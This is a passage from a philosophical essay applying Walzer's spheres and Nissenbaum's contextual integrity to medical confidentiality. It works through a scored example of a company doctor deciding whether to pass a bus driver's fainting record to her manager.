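Medicine has norms about more than who gets treated. Margo Trappenburg argues in *Defending the Medical Sphere* (2025) that Walzer's ideas helped to preserve care according to need while markets spread from the 1980s to the early 2000s, but that other professional norms disappeared, such as the rule that doctors shouldn't advertise. Confidentiality is another norm that isn't about who gets treated. Helen Nissenbaum built on Walzer's spheres in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), arguing that information should flow according to the norms of the context it comes from. She also applied "tyranny", Walzer's word for crossing between spheres, to public surveillance.

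On her account, privacy doesn't require secrecy or complete control over one's data. In Zimmer's (2005) example from *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, discussing your physical condition at a medical appointment is appropriate, but discussing your salary is not. An employer may know your salary but not be entitled to know about your condition.

A description of an information flow specifies five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it passes. A patient describes their symptoms to a doctor in confidence. If the doctor then sells the same facts to an insurer, the flow breaches the norm because the recipient and the conditions have changed.

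A theory that only protected existing norms would be as open to the charge of conservatism as Walzer's. As Diamantis (2025) summarises it in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum's answer is that an information flow that breaks an established norm is suspect, but may be acceptable if it serves general moral and political values, or the purposes of the context, better than the norm does. In medicine, those purposes presumably include curing illness and relieving pain.

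In the middle of the twentieth century, many American doctors hid cancer diagnoses from patients and told their families instead. A doctor who began telling patients the truth would have broken an established norm, so the first step would have flagged the new practice. The second step is to ask whether it serves patients better. If knowing the diagnosis helps patients choose treatments and report symptoms more usefully, the old norm should give way, even though most of the profession accepted it at the time.

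But doctors defended their silence by appealing to the same purpose, because they thought the truth would take away patients' hope. Evidence about how patients react can settle part of that dispute. The purposes of medicine don't settle the rest, which is whether people have a right to know their diagnosis even when it makes them miserable. Nissenbaum can appeal to general moral values here, but they come from outside the context. Her theory avoids conservatism partly by accepting the independent standards that Dworkin said Walzer needed.

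The formal definition has no separate place for purposes, but part of her answer fits within it. If health is on the list of values, the health score for telling the truth is partly a claim about what happens to patients, and it can be wrong even if everyone in the context accepts it. The phrase "shared interpretation" makes this easy to forget.

### One medical record in two contexts

So far each act has belonged to a single context. Suppose a bus driver tells the company's doctor that she has fainted twice, and the doctor considers sending her record to the depot manager. Sending it would be both a disclosure by a doctor and a safety report by a company employee, since the doctor also works for the bus company.

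In the healthcare context, the relevant values are privacy and health. Sending the record scores −0.8 for privacy, because patients expect doctors to keep their secrets. It scores −0.2 for health, because it would keep the driver off the road but discourage other drivers from seeing the doctor. In the workplace context, the values are privacy and safety. Sending the record scores only −0.2 for privacy there, because drivers already have to report anything that affects their driving. Doing nothing scores 0 for every value in both contexts, and the two values in each context have equal weight.

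| | Privacy | Health | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the record, healthcare context | −0.8 | −0.2 | Not on the list | −0.5 |
| Send the record, workplace context | −0.2 | Not on the list | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Everybody can accept all of these scores and still not know what the doctor should do. Walzer's rule against crossing between spheres doesn't help much. It forbids the manager from using power over the driver's job to get medical facts, but keeping passengers safe is a proper concern of a bus company. Dworkin raised the same difficulty about political campaigns, where money mostly buys television time. Some people see this as wealth invading politics and others as free speech, so he thought the question belonged to "no settled sphere".

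Merging the two contexts into one with three values would require choosing between their interpretations of privacy, because a value can have only one pair of judgement functions in a context. If each value has a weight of one third, sending the record scores −0.07 with the healthcare score for privacy and 0.13 with the workplace score, so the doctor's decision depends on which context's interpretation is kept.

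Another possibility is to keep both interpretations as separate values, medical privacy and workplace privacy. With four equal weights, the judgement is −0.1, halfway between the judgements in the two original contexts. But, as with fairness, splitting the label raises its total weight, here from a third to a half for privacy.

It may be better to look for another action. The doctor could tell the manager that the driver is unfit to drive for now, without giving the reason:

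| | Privacy | Health | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report "unfit to drive", healthcare context | −0.2 | 0.4 | Not on the list | 0.1 |
| Report "unfit to drive", workplace context | 0 | Not on the list | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In both contexts, the report is now better than doing nothing or sending the full record, so nobody has to merge the contexts. Nissenbaum's five-part description helps find such options, because one can change the type of information while keeping the sender and recipient the same. This won't always work. For example, if the manager needed to know the cause to protect other staff from an infection, withholding it would defeat the purpose of the report.

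### Drawing the boundary

The bus company could avoid the conflict by declaring that its doctor's office is part of the workplace. The healthcare scores would then no longer apply, and sending the record would be acceptable at 0.3. Whoever draws the boundary can therefore decide the case without disputing any of the scores. Peitler and Schlag's warning about planners who tailor the context also applies to companies.

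New technology makes this easier. When no norms exist yet, Nissenbaum looks for an established context that resembles the new one. She compared search engines to public libraries, where people also do research freely. Using a watch that records your heartbeat could be compared to visiting a doctor, keeping a training diary or buying something from a shop, and the manufacturer would probably prefer the comparison to a shop.

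Diamantis expects such choices to favour companies if courts ever adopt contextual integrity as a legal standard. Even a neutral judge has to choose a comparison and identify the purposes of the context, and a well-funded company can argue for the answers that suit it in case after case. Google, for instance, could defend sharing people's search histories by saying that it helps their research. His prediction is about American courts, and he doesn't claim that other theories of privacy would do better. He also cites work by Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable people, which is close to Okin's complaint about Walzer.

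*The Adjudicating Citizen* (1999) proposes that citizens should decide the boundaries between Walzer's spheres to achieve complex equality. This is more attractive than leaving the decision to the bus company, and it gives citizens a goal that doesn't come from any one sphere. On that view, a boundary that gives managers power over sick drivers would be bad even if it matched how most firms operate. But somebody must first decide who the citizens are. Walzer says that justice in welfare depends on recognising who is a member as well as who is in need, and a driver without citizenship has as much at stake in the company's rule as anyone else.

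### Finding an interpretation and stipulating one

Walzer claims to find the meaning of medical care by studying what Americans say and do. A hospital that has to divide twenty intensive care beds among thirty patients can't wait for such a study. It might stipulate that need means how much a bed would improve a patient's chance of surviving the month. The two procedures could produce identical judgement functions, and the definition of a normative context doesn't include which procedure was used.

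Reporting a shared interpretation differs from stipulating one in what would show that the result is wrong. If a researcher reports that residents share an interpretation of need, and the residents then give conflicting scores to the same treatments, the report is false. Conflicting scores don't refute the hospital's stipulation, because it isn't a claim about what people think. The hospital has to defend it in other ways, such as by showing that it saves more lives or that an elected body approved it. Likewise, the Europe-wide scores for Georgia were harmless as a stipulation, but they would have been false if reported as a finding.

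The distinction is less clear if Dworkin is right that choosing between interpretations takes moral judgement. Walzer's reading of the American record would then be partly a proposal about what Americans should want from medicine. Such a proposal can still become a shared interpretation if people hear the reasons for it and adopt it. Walzer allows for something similar where traditions conflict. He thinks politics can provide a neutral frame in which a common life slowly develops, and he denies that a distribution is just if one side imposed it without negotiation.

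How the hospital describes its rule therefore matters. If it publishes the rule as its own decision and gives reasons, a patient who thinks that need should include pain can object to those reasons. If it presents the rule as what everyone already means by "need", the same patient's objection seems like a misunderstanding of the word.
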